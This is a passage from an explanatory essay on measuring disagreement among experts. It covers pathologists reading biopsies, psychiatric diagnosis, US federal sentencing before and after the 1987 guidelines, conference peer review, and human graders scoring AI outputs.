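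Elmore and colleagues tried two other references, the most common diagnosis among the 74 participants with specialist training in skin pathology and the most common diagnosis among all the participants. Whichever reference they used, more than 40% of readings in each of classes II, III and IV disagreed with it. A majority of the participants can share a bias, so agreement with the majority isn't much better as a test of truth. The choice of reference doesn't affect the system noise of 0.78 of a class.

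Following patients over time offers a more independent check. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish experts reviewed ten breast biopsies on which a local group had failed to agree. In all ten cases, surgeons had later removed more tissue and found no cancer or remaining atypia, and the first annual mammogram was normal. But atypia indicates a higher risk of cancer, so a woman can have it and never develop the disease. Nobody can find out what the tissue would have become once a surgeon has removed it.

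Other researchers reuse the panel's answers. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* took its standard for 240 digital breast slides from the consensus diagnoses of three experienced pathologists. Software that scored 100% against such a standard would have repeated the panel's mistakes.

### From the test set to the clinic

The researchers filled both test sets with difficult cases because a random sample of 240 biopsies would have contained too few of the rarer diagnoses. Ninety percent of the skin cases were in classes II to V, whereas 83% of such biopsies in a large health plan in the Pacific Northwest were in class I.

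Elmore and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting: they calculated agreement within each class of the panel's diagnoses, then combined the classes in the proportions seen in practice. With the health plan's proportions, the sum is

(0.831 × 92%) + (0.083 × 25%) + (0.045 × 40%) + (0.022 × 43%) + (0.019 × 72%) ≈ 83%.

The published estimate is 82.8%, compared with 52% in the test set. The pathologists' readings are the same in both calculations.

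The higher figure sounds reassuring, but a pathologist who put every slide in class I without looking would agree with the panel on 83.1% of them. Almost any measure dominated by easy cases has this weakness. A patient who has just received a diagnosis needs to know how often the panel would confirm *that* diagnosis, and the answer depends on how common each class is. For class II, the calculation for 10,000 biopsies looks like this:

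| Panel's class | Biopsies | Share that pathologists put in class II | Number put in class II |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 8,313 | 5.3% | 445 |
| II | 827 | 24.7% | 204 |
| III | 450 | 23.1% | 104 |
| IV | 216 | 8.1% | 18 |
| V | 193 | 3.8% | 7 |
| **Total** | | | **778** |

The panel would confirm 204 of the 778 class II diagnoses, or 26%. More than half of the 778 would be for slides that the panel put in class I. Pathologists rarely raise a class I slide to class II, but there are so many class I slides that these errors outnumber the correct class II diagnoses.

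The panel would confirm 92% of diagnoses in class I, 35% in class III, 51% in class IV and 78% in class V. It would downgrade about 16% of the invasive melanoma diagnoses to class I or II, and it would find invasive melanoma in about 0.5% of the patients whose pathologists had chosen class I or II.

Reweighting also nearly eliminates the pathologists' tendency to choose less serious classes than the panel. In practice, they would choose a less serious class in 9.2% of cases and a more serious one in 8.0%. The test set exaggerated the imbalance because it had few benign slides to overrate and many serious ones to underrate. The bias an audit measures on a selected set of cases can therefore be very different from the bias in everyday work, even if the reference is perfect.

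The breast researchers made the same correction for US women in their fifties. Overall agreement with the panel rose from 75.3% to 92.3%, with 4.6% of diagnoses too serious and 3.2% not serious enough. The panel would confirm about 97% of benign diagnoses and 98% of invasive cancers. It would confirm fewer in the middle categories, according to the researchers' estimates quoted in The ASCO Post. For atypia, 53.6% of diagnoses would be too serious and 8.6% not serious enough, so the panel would confirm only about 38%. For DCIS, the figures are 18.5% and 11.8%, which leaves about 70%.

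The correction improved the average by 17 percentage points, but an atypia diagnosis still looks unreliable. The 38% here and the 48% in the first table measure different things. The 48% is how often pathologists diagnosed atypia when reading cases the panel had called atypia, while the 38% is the share of pathologists' atypia diagnoses that the panel would support.

Case selection also complicates comparisons between specialties. Elmore and colleagues call their results more pronounced than those in other fields, such as breast biopsy and mammogram reading. But 30% of the breast test cases were benign without atypia, while only 10% of the skin cases were in class I. The skin study also used five classes instead of four, which gave pathologists another boundary to disagree about. Skin biopsies may well be harder to read, but the raw percentages aren't enough to show it.

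### One slide and no colleagues

In ordinary practice, a pathologist can look at more slides from the same biopsy, order special stains and ask a colleague. According to The ASCO Post, the breast biopsy researchers accept that accuracy in practice may be higher for these reasons.

The pathologists marked the cases on which they would have wanted a second opinion. They agreed with the panel on 63% of those readings, compared with 82% of the others. The marked readings were about a third of the total but contained slightly more than half of all the disagreements, so colleagues might have caught many errors. But nearly half of the disagreements were on cases where the pathologist saw no need to ask.

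The pathologists' confidence was a weaker guide. They agreed with the panel on 79% of the readings they felt confident about and 60% of the rest. But they felt confident so often that those readings still accounted for about 70% of the disagreements.

Test conditions can't explain all the variation, because it also appears in routine work. *Significant inter- and intra-laboratory variation in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* used reports on 4,901 Dutch patients. In one laboratory, individual pathologists placed between 15.4% and 76.9% of their DCIS cases in the middle grade. They had their usual slides and colleagues, but they also had different patients, and many had graded only about fifteen cases, so chance must account for some of that range. Still, across the eight laboratories examined in detail, more than a quarter of the pathologists differed significantly from the national proportions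 for the two higher grades.

A specialist melanoma unit provides a closer comparison because its reviewers looked at the same growths as the original pathologists. According to *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists reviewed 121 cases and disagreed in some way with the first diagnosis in 56% of them. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.48. The final diagnosis was radically different in a quarter of the cases, and the specialists diagnosed melanoma in five patients whose moles the original pathologists had called benign.

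These reviewers worked with a team that had the clinical findings and magnified images of the skin, and cases that reach a referral centre are probably harder than average. Part of the gap may therefore come from their extra information and expertise rather than from noise. To separate the two, a hospital could give half of the reviewers only the original slides and the other half the full file.

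### Two interviews with the same patient

Psychiatrists have no slide to pass around. The patient answers questions, and a second clinician may ask different questions or get different answers.

In earlier reliability research, clinicians often rated the same interview. Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues (2010), in *Moving Toward DSM-5*, point out that this leaves out major sources of error, because interviewers differ in how they apply the criteria and patients' answers change from day to day. The American Psychiatric Association tested the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, more strictly. Two clinicians at each of eleven academic centres independently interviewed the same patients on separate occasions, using their usual methods (*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, 2013). The interviews were four hours to two weeks apart (*Part III*).

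Some of the results from the DSM-5 field trials were poor. Kappa for major depressive disorder was 0.28, a level that *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* describes as "questionable". For schizophrenia it was 0.46, according to pre-publication press reports relayed by the blog Dx Revision Watch in *More Kappa data from DSM-5 field trials*. The same reports gave schizophrenia a kappa of 0.76 in the trials of the previous edition and 0.81 in those of DSM-III.

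Kappa is easier to picture when converted to the chance that a second clinician confirms a diagnosis. If clinicians diagnose a share p of patients with a disorder, that chance is p + kappa × (1 − p). If they diagnose major depression in 30% of a clinic's patients with a kappa of 0.28, the second clinician would confirm about half of the diagnoses. If they diagnosed schizophrenia equally often, the second clinician would confirm 62% of the diagnoses at a kappa of 0.46 and 87% at a kappa of 0.81.

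Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials* defended the trials. Three diagnoses had "unacceptable" reliability, and the manual's authors had since rewritten or dropped them. Six more, including major depressive disorder and generalised anxiety disorder, had low but acceptable reliability, and critics treated these six as evidence that the trials were flawed.

The fall in kappa for schizophrenia doesn't show that psychiatrists had become worse at recognising it. Darrel Regier, one of Kraemer's co-authors, said the new kappa came from a "totally different design". The design can't fully explain every comparison, since *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* notes that the DSM-III trials also sought representative patients and used ordinary clinical interviews. It adds that researchers in 1980 paid little attention to how precise their kappas were. The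 DSM-5 team aimed for standard errors below 0.1, and even a standard error of 0.1 leaves a margin of about 0.2 on either side of the estimate.

The kappas are hard to use in a noise audit mainly because they combine disagreement between clinicians with changes in the patient. Someone who feels better after ten days may truthfully give different answers, and two perfect clinicians would then reach different diagnoses. Patients would get inconsistent diagnoses either way, but retraining clinicians would fix only the disagreement between clinicians. Showing a recording of the first interview to several other clinicians would measure disagreement about identical evidence, and showing it to the first clinician again months later would measure occasion noise.

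The boundary problem from the biopsies also arises in psychiatry, where a patient with one symptom too few doesn't get the diagnosis. Researchers compared two DSM-5 interview methods on 711 people from a US national survey. Clinicians conducted one of the interviews without knowing the results of the other. Kappas for agreement on depressive disorders, anxiety disorders and post-traumatic stress disorder ranged from 0.24 to 0.59. Intraclass correlations for the number of symptoms or criteria recorded were higher, at 0.53 to 0.81, because the two methods often recorded similar numbers for a patient but disagreed on the diagnosis.

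## Reducing the variation and testing whether it fell

Most of the studies described so far measured disagreement without trying to reduce it. The main exception is US federal sentencing, where Congress introduced mandatory guidelines in the 1980s, partly because of studies like these. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Court records show how much judges' average sentences converged while the guidelines were mandatory.

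### From complaint to mandatory guidelines

Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, argued in the early 1970s that judges' freedom in sentencing was "terrifying and intolerable" in a society committed to the rule of law. He helped organise the Second Circuit study, and its results seemed to prove him right. According to *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999), liberals who wanted equal treatment found allies in conservatives who also thought judges were too lenient. Senators Edward Kennedy, a liberal, and Strom Thurmond, a conservative, sponsored the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984.

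Anderson and colleagues cite Milton Heumann, who led a reanalysis of the Second Circuit data and attributed much of the apparent disagreement to judges' different assumptions about how long a defendant would serve before parole. The 1979 survey avoided this problem because its judges stated the time to be served.

The act abolished parole and created the US Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines took effect in November 1987. A judge scores the defendant's criminal record and the seriousness of the offence, which includes facts such as the amount of drugs or money involved. The two scores determine which of 258 boxes in a table applies, and each box gives a range of prison terms. The top of the range can exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is larger. Judges could go outside the range only for limited reasons, which they had to state on the record and which a higher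 court could review (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999, *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*).

In principle, the table limits both level noise and pattern noise, because it fixes the weight of each fact as well as the general level of punishment. If two judges put a defendant in the same box and stay within its range, their sentences can differ by at most 22% of the average of the two, except for short terms where the six-month rule applies. In the 1979 survey, the average gap between two judges was about 70% of the average sentence.

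### Using random assignment as a test

Hofer and colleagues considered repeating the Second Circuit study under the guidelines but doubted the comparison would be fair. The old case reports might lack facts that the guidelines require, and a paper exercise would miss the effects of plea bargaining. They used court records instead, as did Anderson and colleagues.

Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, using shuffled cards, envelopes drawn from a hopper or, in many courts by the 1990s, software. Over enough cases, every judge in an office gets a similar mix of crimes and defendants, so a lasting difference between two judges' average sentences must come from the judges. Because the defendants are real, this comparison avoids the main weakness of the paper exercises.

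But no defendant appears before two judges, so the test detects only level noise. It would find no difference between Judges A and B in the first section's invented sentencing table, because their averages match. Hofer and colleagues call the gap between averages the "tip of the iceberg". If the guidelines greatly reduced pattern noise, this test would not show the reduction.

Chance also creates gaps between judges' averages. Anderson and colleagues' data for 1986–87 had about 82 cases per judge, and the average sentence was 29 months, with a standard deviation of 57 months. The standard error of one judge's average was therefore about 57 ÷ √82, or 6.3 months. Two equally severe judges would still differ by about 7 months on average, which is 24% of the average sentence. Anderson and colleagues got the same 24% when they randomly assigned the real sentences to judges.

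The average gap they observed was 31%. Because the squares subtract, the part due to the judges is roughly √(31² − 24²), or a little under 20%. Their full statistical model, which allows for the many cases that end without a prison term, gives 17%.

The Sentencing Commission's own evaluation in 1991 instead compared cases that the guidelines treat as similar. Anderson and colleagues object that this made success almost automatic, because only a departure from the guidelines counted as unwarranted disparity, and judges followed the guidelines more closely once they had to.

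The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) uses a different measure to compare judges within the same city. The Commission calculated each sentence's percentage difference from the guideline minimum, then compared each judge's average with the city's average. This adjusts for case differences that the guidelines recognise. But the method wouldn't detect whether a prosecutor's choice of charges had lowered the guideline minimum itself.

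### Before and after 1987

Anderson and colleagues analysed 77,201 cases from 26 court offices between July 1981 and December 1993. They used statistical tests and interviews with court clerks to check that the offices assigned cases at random. They counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero, because courts assign a case to a judge before anyone knows how it will end.

| | 1986–87 | 1988–93 |
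|---|---|---|
| Average sentence | 29 months | 35 months |
| Expected gap between two judges' averages | 17% | 11% |
| The same gap in months | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Level noise (the gap divided by 1.13) | 15% | 10% |

The percentage gap fell by about a third, but the gap in months fell by only a fifth, because sentences became longer.

Even the earlier figure is well below the 1979 survey's, where level noise was about 36% of the average sentence. This is partly because judges in the court records are compared only with others in the same office, which leaves out regional differences. An office with two or three judges will also usually show less spread than the wider pool they come from.

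Before the guidelines, judges' relative severity was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.70 to 0.75 between one two-year period and the next. When a defendant drew a severe judge, that severity was therefore mostly a lasting habit rather than specific to that period.

It is less certain that the guidelines caused the fall. Congress had enacted severe mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially. The largest drop came in 1988–89, when the guidelines applied to only about half of newly filed cases. The size of the drop also depends on the years compared. With the transition year of 1988 left out, the gap among judges who served in both 1986–87 and 1989–90 fell only from 17% to 13%, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.

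Hofer and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Sentencing Commission, concluded that the guidelines had "modest but meaningful success". Anderson and colleagues report that an earlier version of that analysis followed 42 judges and found that differences between judges' averages accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.08% in 1994–95. Both shares look small because crimes differ so much. Their square roots compare the spread of judges' averages with the overall spread of sentences, and that ratio fell by about a third, much as in Anderson and colleagues' own results.

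The improvement was uneven. Hofer and colleagues found none for some types of case, and for others found it in only some cities. They also report evidence that regional differences in drug trafficking sentences had grown. Anderson and colleagues had doubts about the data. They thought that only three of the 13 districts in this and two other studies had consistently assigned cases at random.

### The prosecutor's share of the decision

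With a fixed table, the charges and the agreed facts largely determine the sentence, so critics argued that discretion had simply moved from judges to prosecutors. For example, the guidelines allowed a shorter sentence for a defendant who helped to prosecute others, but only if the prosecutor asked for it. Anderson and colleagues report that in 1994 judges granted such reductions in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. An undercover agent could also influence a sentence by deciding how much of a drug to buy.

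The random-assignment test compares only judges, so it can't measure disparity that comes from plea bargaining. Hofer and colleagues cite research that found plea bargaining circumvented the guidelines in 20% to 35% of cases. They also cite a survey in which 73% of district judges called plea bargains a source of hidden disparity.

As safeguards, the guidelines told judges to consider a defendant's actual conduct, including some conduct outside the charges, and to review plea agreements before accepting them. The Justice Department also discouraged prosecutors from filing charges that were too light. Hofer and colleagues say it is unclear how well these measures worked. Prosecutors also chose the charges before 1987, but judges and parole boards could offset those choices much more easily at that time.

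The rules also left room for noise. In a small noise audit that Hofer and colleagues describe, 46 probation officers from around the country applied the guidelines to the same four-person drug conspiracy. Their results for the least important defendant ranged from one to five years in prison. The disagreement came from a complicated rule about which drugs to count against each defendant, which the Commission clarified later that year.

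The end of parole also makes the guidelines' effect harder to judge. Before 1987, parole officials set release dates using their own table, which may already have evened out much of the difference in time served. If so, the guidelines improved the consistency of announced sentences more than that of time served. Anderson and colleagues reply that the announced sentence matters in itself, because the judge uses it to state publicly how seriously the community takes the crime.

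### Treating unlike cases alike

Giving every case the same answer would remove all noise but could increase error. In the invented sentencing table, the judges' average sentences for the three offenders were 3, 6 and 9 years, and system noise was 2 years. A law that gave all three offenders 6 years would cut the noise to zero. But if the averages were the right sentences, the forger would serve three years too many and the armed robber three too few. The mean squared error would be (9 + 0 + 9) ÷ 3, or 6, compared with 4 for the inconsistent judges.

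The federal guidelines are far more detailed than that, but critics objected that they still ignored relevant facts. Some argued that white-collar offenders who have already lost their careers and reputations should get less prison time, and that the guidelines stopped judges from taking those losses into account. In a 1996 survey, 73% of district judges said mandatory guidelines were unnecessary.

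Hofer and colleagues give an example of why the argument is hard to settle. Many people would want a judge to consider that a defendant has young children to care for. Yet a childless person guilty of the same crime might reasonably resent the difference, and judges who are free to weigh family duties will weigh them differently. Defenders of the guidelines would rather have a commission decide such questions once, for everybody. They could add that judges could still depart from the range in unusual cases, and did so about one time in ten.

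Critics could also say the guidelines made sentences more alike mainly by eliminating lenient ones. The rise in the average sentence is consistent with that, although mandatory minimums contributed to the rise. Guidelines don't have to make sentences harsher, since Congress could have chosen a table with shorter terms and the same consistency. The loss of individual treatment is harder to avoid, and the gap between judges' average sentences doesn't measure it.

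### After *Booker*

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they required judges to increase sentences based on facts no jury had found. The Court kept the guidelines as advice. Judges still had to calculate the range, but they had much more freedom to sentence outside it.

*Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices*, by the Syracuse University research centre TRAC, compared judges' median sentences within 154 courthouses, using records on 371,826 defendants from October 2006 to September 2011. It found statistically significant differences in 95 courthouses (62%), compared with about eight expected by chance alone.

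Because each judge had sentenced more than 400 defendants on average, even a small difference could be statistically significant. But some gaps were very large. The median drug sentence ranged from 60 to 121.5 months among four judges in Dallas, and from 30 to 87 months among judges in Alexandria, Virginia. In Minnesota the judges agreed fairly closely.

The Dallas and Alexandria figures compare the most and least severe judges in courthouses that TRAC chose as illustrations, so they aren't comparable to the 11% gap between two typical judges. TRAC also counted every defendant, while Anderson and colleagues counted one per case. One judge often sentences all the members of a drug conspiracy, so a single large conspiracy could shift that judge's median in TRAC's data.

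TRAC found that judges in many courthouses differed under advisory guidelines, but its results don't show whether *Booker* made the differences larger, because it didn't measure earlier years in the same way.

### Conferring with colleagues

Before the guidelines, a few federal courts tried a milder remedy, the sentencing council, in which judges discussed a case with the colleague who would pass sentence. That colleague still made the final decision alone.

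The Second Circuit study offers an indirect test of sentencing councils. Its ten judges from the Eastern District of New York had all taken part in councils for at least two years, but they worked alone in the study. In the bank robbery case, five of them gave 15 years in prison, and the others gave 10, 10, 8, 6 and 5. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that years of discussion had done little to create a common approach. The study couldn't test whether discussing a case in a council changes the sentence.

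The Federal Judicial Center's *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981) compared sentences before and after three courts introduced councils. The researchers used cases from 1955 to 1969, including some from Philadelphia, which had no council, to check for general trends. They divided the results into 30 categories by court, type of crime and aspect of the sentence:

| Court | Disparity fell | No change | Disparity rose |
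|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Detroit | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Brooklyn | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The researchers hadn't expected any increases. They suggest that Brooklyn's councils did badly because three judges dealt with many cases in a short time while other judges waited their turn, and nobody seemed concerned if they disagreed. Judges could learn how far apart they were without having time to do anything about it. The Federal Judicial Center warns that councils can polarise attitudes to sentencing.

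This explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after seeing the results, and they studied only three courts. For a third of the categories, they had only the percentage of defendants who went to prison, and they acknowledge that a change in that percentage could mean either more disparity or less.

A sentencing council may have a small effect on the cases it discusses even if it doesn't change how judges think. By one estimate, the Chicago and Brooklyn councils removed about 10% of the disparity in the cases they heard.

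Averaging would remove much more variation. If three judges each chose a sentence independently and the court imposed the average, sentences would vary about 42% less between panels than between individual judges. The judges wouldn't have to persuade each other, whereas in a council, a judge can ignore the advice, or all three can follow the most confident speaker, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about the case.

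Discussion has one advantage over averaging because it can correct a mistake most people made. The breast biopsy panel corrected its diagnosis of the invasive cancer that two of its three specialists had first missed. An organisation can get some of both benefits by collecting written judgments, then holding a discussion, and then averaging everyone's revised answers.

### Trying a remedy in a company or hospital

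The accounts of Kahneman's insurance audit describe one round of judgments and no second audit after a remedy. The large pathology studies measured disagreement but didn't test a way to reduce it. It is unclear whether any other insurer or hospital has published audits from both before and after a remedy.

Such a test would be easier for an insurer than for Congress. Hofer and colleagues point out that the ideal experiment would have introduced the guidelines in a randomly chosen half of the states, which they considered unethical. An insurer could have all its underwriters price one set of cases, have a random half start using new pricing guidelines, and then have everyone price a second, similar set. The half without the new guidelines would show how much disagreement changes anyway, perhaps because people learn from taking part.

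If each person priced several cases, the insurer could measure pattern noise as well as level noise. If the cases were disguised old files with known claims, it could also check whether the guidelines had made the prices more accurate or only more alike.

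## Measuring agreement among experts who grade AI work

The closest precedent for grading long pieces of AI work, such as legal memos, is the peer review of research papers, because reviewers also judge long documents without an answer key. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice audited its own reviewing for noise by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. A few recent studies have also asked several experts to grade the same AI output.

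### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They chose about 170 of the 1,678 submissions. They divided the reviewers into two groups at random, and divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand so that both groups had the necessary expertise. The two committees worked independently, and authors wrote a separate reply to each. These are the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

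| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepts** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejects** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence report 25.0%). If each committee had accepted papers at random at its actual rate, they would have disagreed on 39%, so kappa is 0.33.

The committees agreed mostly on rejections. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, and Committee 2 would have accepted only 22 of them. If different people had reviewed the submissions, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

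Cortes had predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence had predicted 20%. The median guess in a public forecast was around 30%. These predictions were much better than the insurance executives'. Many researchers were still surprised to hear that half the accepted papers would have been different, even though that figure comes from the same four numbers as the disagreement rate.

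*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports the larger 2021 experiment, in which the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. According to Huang's *The Review Lottery* (2026), one committee accepted 206 of the 882 papers and the other accepted 195, but both accepted only 99 of the same papers. Random decisions would have produced 35% disagreement, and kappa is 0.34. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted and 85% of those the other rejected.

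The two experiments had very similar results, but the 2014 figure for accepted papers has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate change between the two years.

### Reviewers who talk to each other

Cortes and Lawrence also divided the variance of about 6,000 review scores, on a ten-point scale, into three parts. The quality that all reviewers of a paper recognised had a variance of 1.28. Differences in reviewers' general severity contributed 0.24, and the rest of each reviewer's opinion contributed 1.27. In the terms of a noise audit,

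system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², or 1.51 = 0.24 + 1.27,

with any occasion noise inside the pattern noise. System noise is therefore about 1.2 points. Severity accounts for only 16% of the squared noise, compared with about a third for the federal judges in 1979. The reliability of one reviewer is 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.51), or 0.46. One judge's sentence had the same reliability, but this is a coincidence, since both figures depend on how much the papers or the offenders differed.

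Cortes and Lawrence remove severity first, which raises the reliability to 0.50. They consider this consistent with the 0.55 correlation they observed between the two committees' average scores. But 0.50 is the expected correlation between two *single* reviewers. Averaging the scores of three reviewers from each committee should cancel out much of the individual opinion and raise the correlation to 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The observed correlation has a standard error of 0.065, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.55 and 0.75.

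A plausible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influence one another. If their scores move closer together after they discuss the paper and read the authors' reply, the statistical model wrongly counts this as agreement about quality. Huang, an independent researcher, describes the same problem in reviews from ICLR, another machine learning conference. In 2020, 24% of papers received the same score from all their reviewers, whereas the fitted model predicted 19%.

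Huang estimates from the ICLR scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers in each year from 2017 to 2025. These estimates are probably a little low, because the method underestimated disagreement in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment when Huang assumed four reviewers per paper. Studies of AI work should also calculate agreement from the scores that graders gave before any discussion.

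Cortes and Lawrence also looked for evidence that the scores were right by comparing them with the papers' citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, there was almost no correlation (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. However, the accepted papers had all scored fairly well, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality.

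### Choosing between two deliverables

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional work from 44 occupations. Professionals wrote the tasks based on their own jobs, and each task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The headline results compare whole deliverables, without separate marks for qualities such as accuracy and style.

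Three graders judged each AI deliverable against a human expert's. A grader's verdict counts as 1 for a preference for the AI deliverable, 0 for the human one and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts, H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Two identical verdicts therefore score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie paired with a preference scores 0.5. The average was 70.8%.

The 70.8% agreement rate needs a comparison with chance. Two graders who chose at random and never declared a tie would agree 50% of the time. But if the human deliverable won 80% of the comparisons, two graders who independently picked it at that rate, regardless of quality, would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and 70.8% would be barely better than chance. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. They say that measures such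 as kappa are less directly applicable because the verdicts are ordered, but weighted kappa is designed for ordered data.

The average also doesn't show how disagreement is distributed across tasks. Assuming no ties, graders would agree 70.8% of the time if each had an 82% chance of picking the better deliverable in every comparison, or if about 42% of the comparisons were obvious and the rest were coin tosses. More graders would help on every task in the first case, but would add nothing on most tasks in the second. Publishing how often all three graders agreed on each task would help distinguish these cases.

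Patwardhan and colleagues built an AI grader that agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time, which they compare with the 70.8% agreement among humans. An AI grader might be able to exceed the human figure, depending on why the experts disagree. A perfect grader would agree with each human 82% of the time in the 82% example, but only 70.8% of the time in the coin-toss example.

As a further check on the grading, experts looked again at deliverables from comparisons that OpenAI's GPT-5 model had lost and rated how serious the failures were. In about 23% of the ratings, they disagreed with the original grader and judged the AI's work to be better. In about another 29%, they judged it bad or catastrophic. Most often, they found it acceptable but weaker than the human's.

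Graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. If most graders dislike AI-written prose, recognising it would make them agree more often without making their verdicts more accurate.

### A shared rubric for hearing consultations

Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared their AI system with 17 practising audiologists (hearing specialists) in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*. In each of 58 simulated cases, the AI system and one of the audiologists held separate text conversations with the same AI-simulated patient. Four audiologists then scored the anonymised transcripts against a detailed rubric, with two rating each transcript. These raters were either from outside the group of 17 or members of it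 who never rated their own consultations.

The rubric had 21 items, covering the patient's history, communication, and diagnosis and treatment. Fourteen used graded scales and seven were yes-or-no questions about safety. The raters had a one-hour orientation and practised on three cases, yet the ICC for one rater's overall score was 0.57 when differences in severity between raters are counted as noise.

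Even 0.57 owes a lot to the mixture of transcripts. The AI's consultations averaged 4.30 out of 5 and the humans' 2.96, so raters could achieve a fair amount of agreement just by scoring one group higher than the other. Li and colleagues' published means, standard deviations and ICCs allow a rough estimate of this effect:

| | Variance |
|---|---|
| Gap between AI and human consultations | 0.45 |
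| Other real differences between consultations | 0.09 |
| Noise in one rater's score | 0.40 |

With all the transcripts together, the ICC is (0.45 + 0.09) ÷ (0.45 + 0.09 + 0.40), or 0.57. Without the gap between the groups, it would be 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.40), or about 0.2. The calculation assumes equal noise for both groups, but the raters must have disagreed less about the AI's consultations than about the humans', because the AI's average scores varied less than this much noise would produce. Even so, a developer who used the same raters to choose between two good versions of the AI shouldn't expect an ICC of 0.57.

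The study's main result doesn't depend on high agreement, because the difference is large enough to show despite a lot of noise. The AI's average score was higher in all 58 cases, and when the same person had rated both consultations in a case, that person preferred the AI's in 107 of 115 pairs.

Bias is a bigger worry. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their test was circular, because they had used the same 21 items to tune the AI's instructions, while the human audiologists never saw them. If the rubric rewards things that matter little to patients, raters could agree perfectly and still give the AI too much credit.

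### Why an ICC can be negative

In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether a package of research instructions and tools helped AI systems plan and analyse a study that would use public genetic data to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Six models produced 21 outputs, nine without the package and 12 with it. Two experts rated every output without knowing which ones were produced with the package, using seven-point items that covered the study's methods, limitations and overall quality.

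Outputs produced with the package averaged 5.50 for overall quality, 0.39 points higher than the 5.11 average for the others. The two experts' ratings of the same output differed by 0.67 points on average. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single rating was −0.15.

An ICC is a share of variance, so its true value can't be negative. The estimate can fall below zero in a small sample, when the outputs' average scores differ even less than the raters' disagreement alone would lead one to expect. Yao and colleagues point out that this can happen when the outputs vary little in quality. Two invented sets of four outputs show the effect:

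| | Grader A | Grader B | Average gap between graders | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of very different quality | 2, 4, 5, 7 | 3, 3, 6, 6 | 1 point | 0.86 |
| Outputs of similar quality | 5, 6, 5, 5 | 6, 5, 6, 4 | 1 point | −0.20 |

The graders differ by exactly one point on every output in both sets. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) is high on the first set because it contains a very bad output and a very good one, and low on the second because its outputs are nearly equal. A reader who sees only a low ICC can't tell whether the graders are careless or the outputs are nearly equal.

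To help separate these explanations, evaluators could report the disagreement in points as well as the ICC, as Yao and colleagues do, and add a few outputs with deliberate flaws. Graders who reliably mark those down can recognise poor work, so their low ICC on the remaining outputs would more likely come from real similarity among those outputs.

The 0.67 is a gap between two individual ratings, while the 0.39 is the difference between an average of 24 ratings and an average of 18. Averaging removes some of the noise, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. The stronger reason for caution is that the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.04 to 0.90, which includes zero. The experts also rated only one task, so even a precise result would be weak evidence about other kinds of medical research.

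### Judging one criticism at a time

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists in the relevant fields spent 469 hours judging them, using written definitions. They first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether it came with enough evidence.

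A second scientist judged 908 of the criticisms:

| | Criticisms judged twice | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Evidence | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

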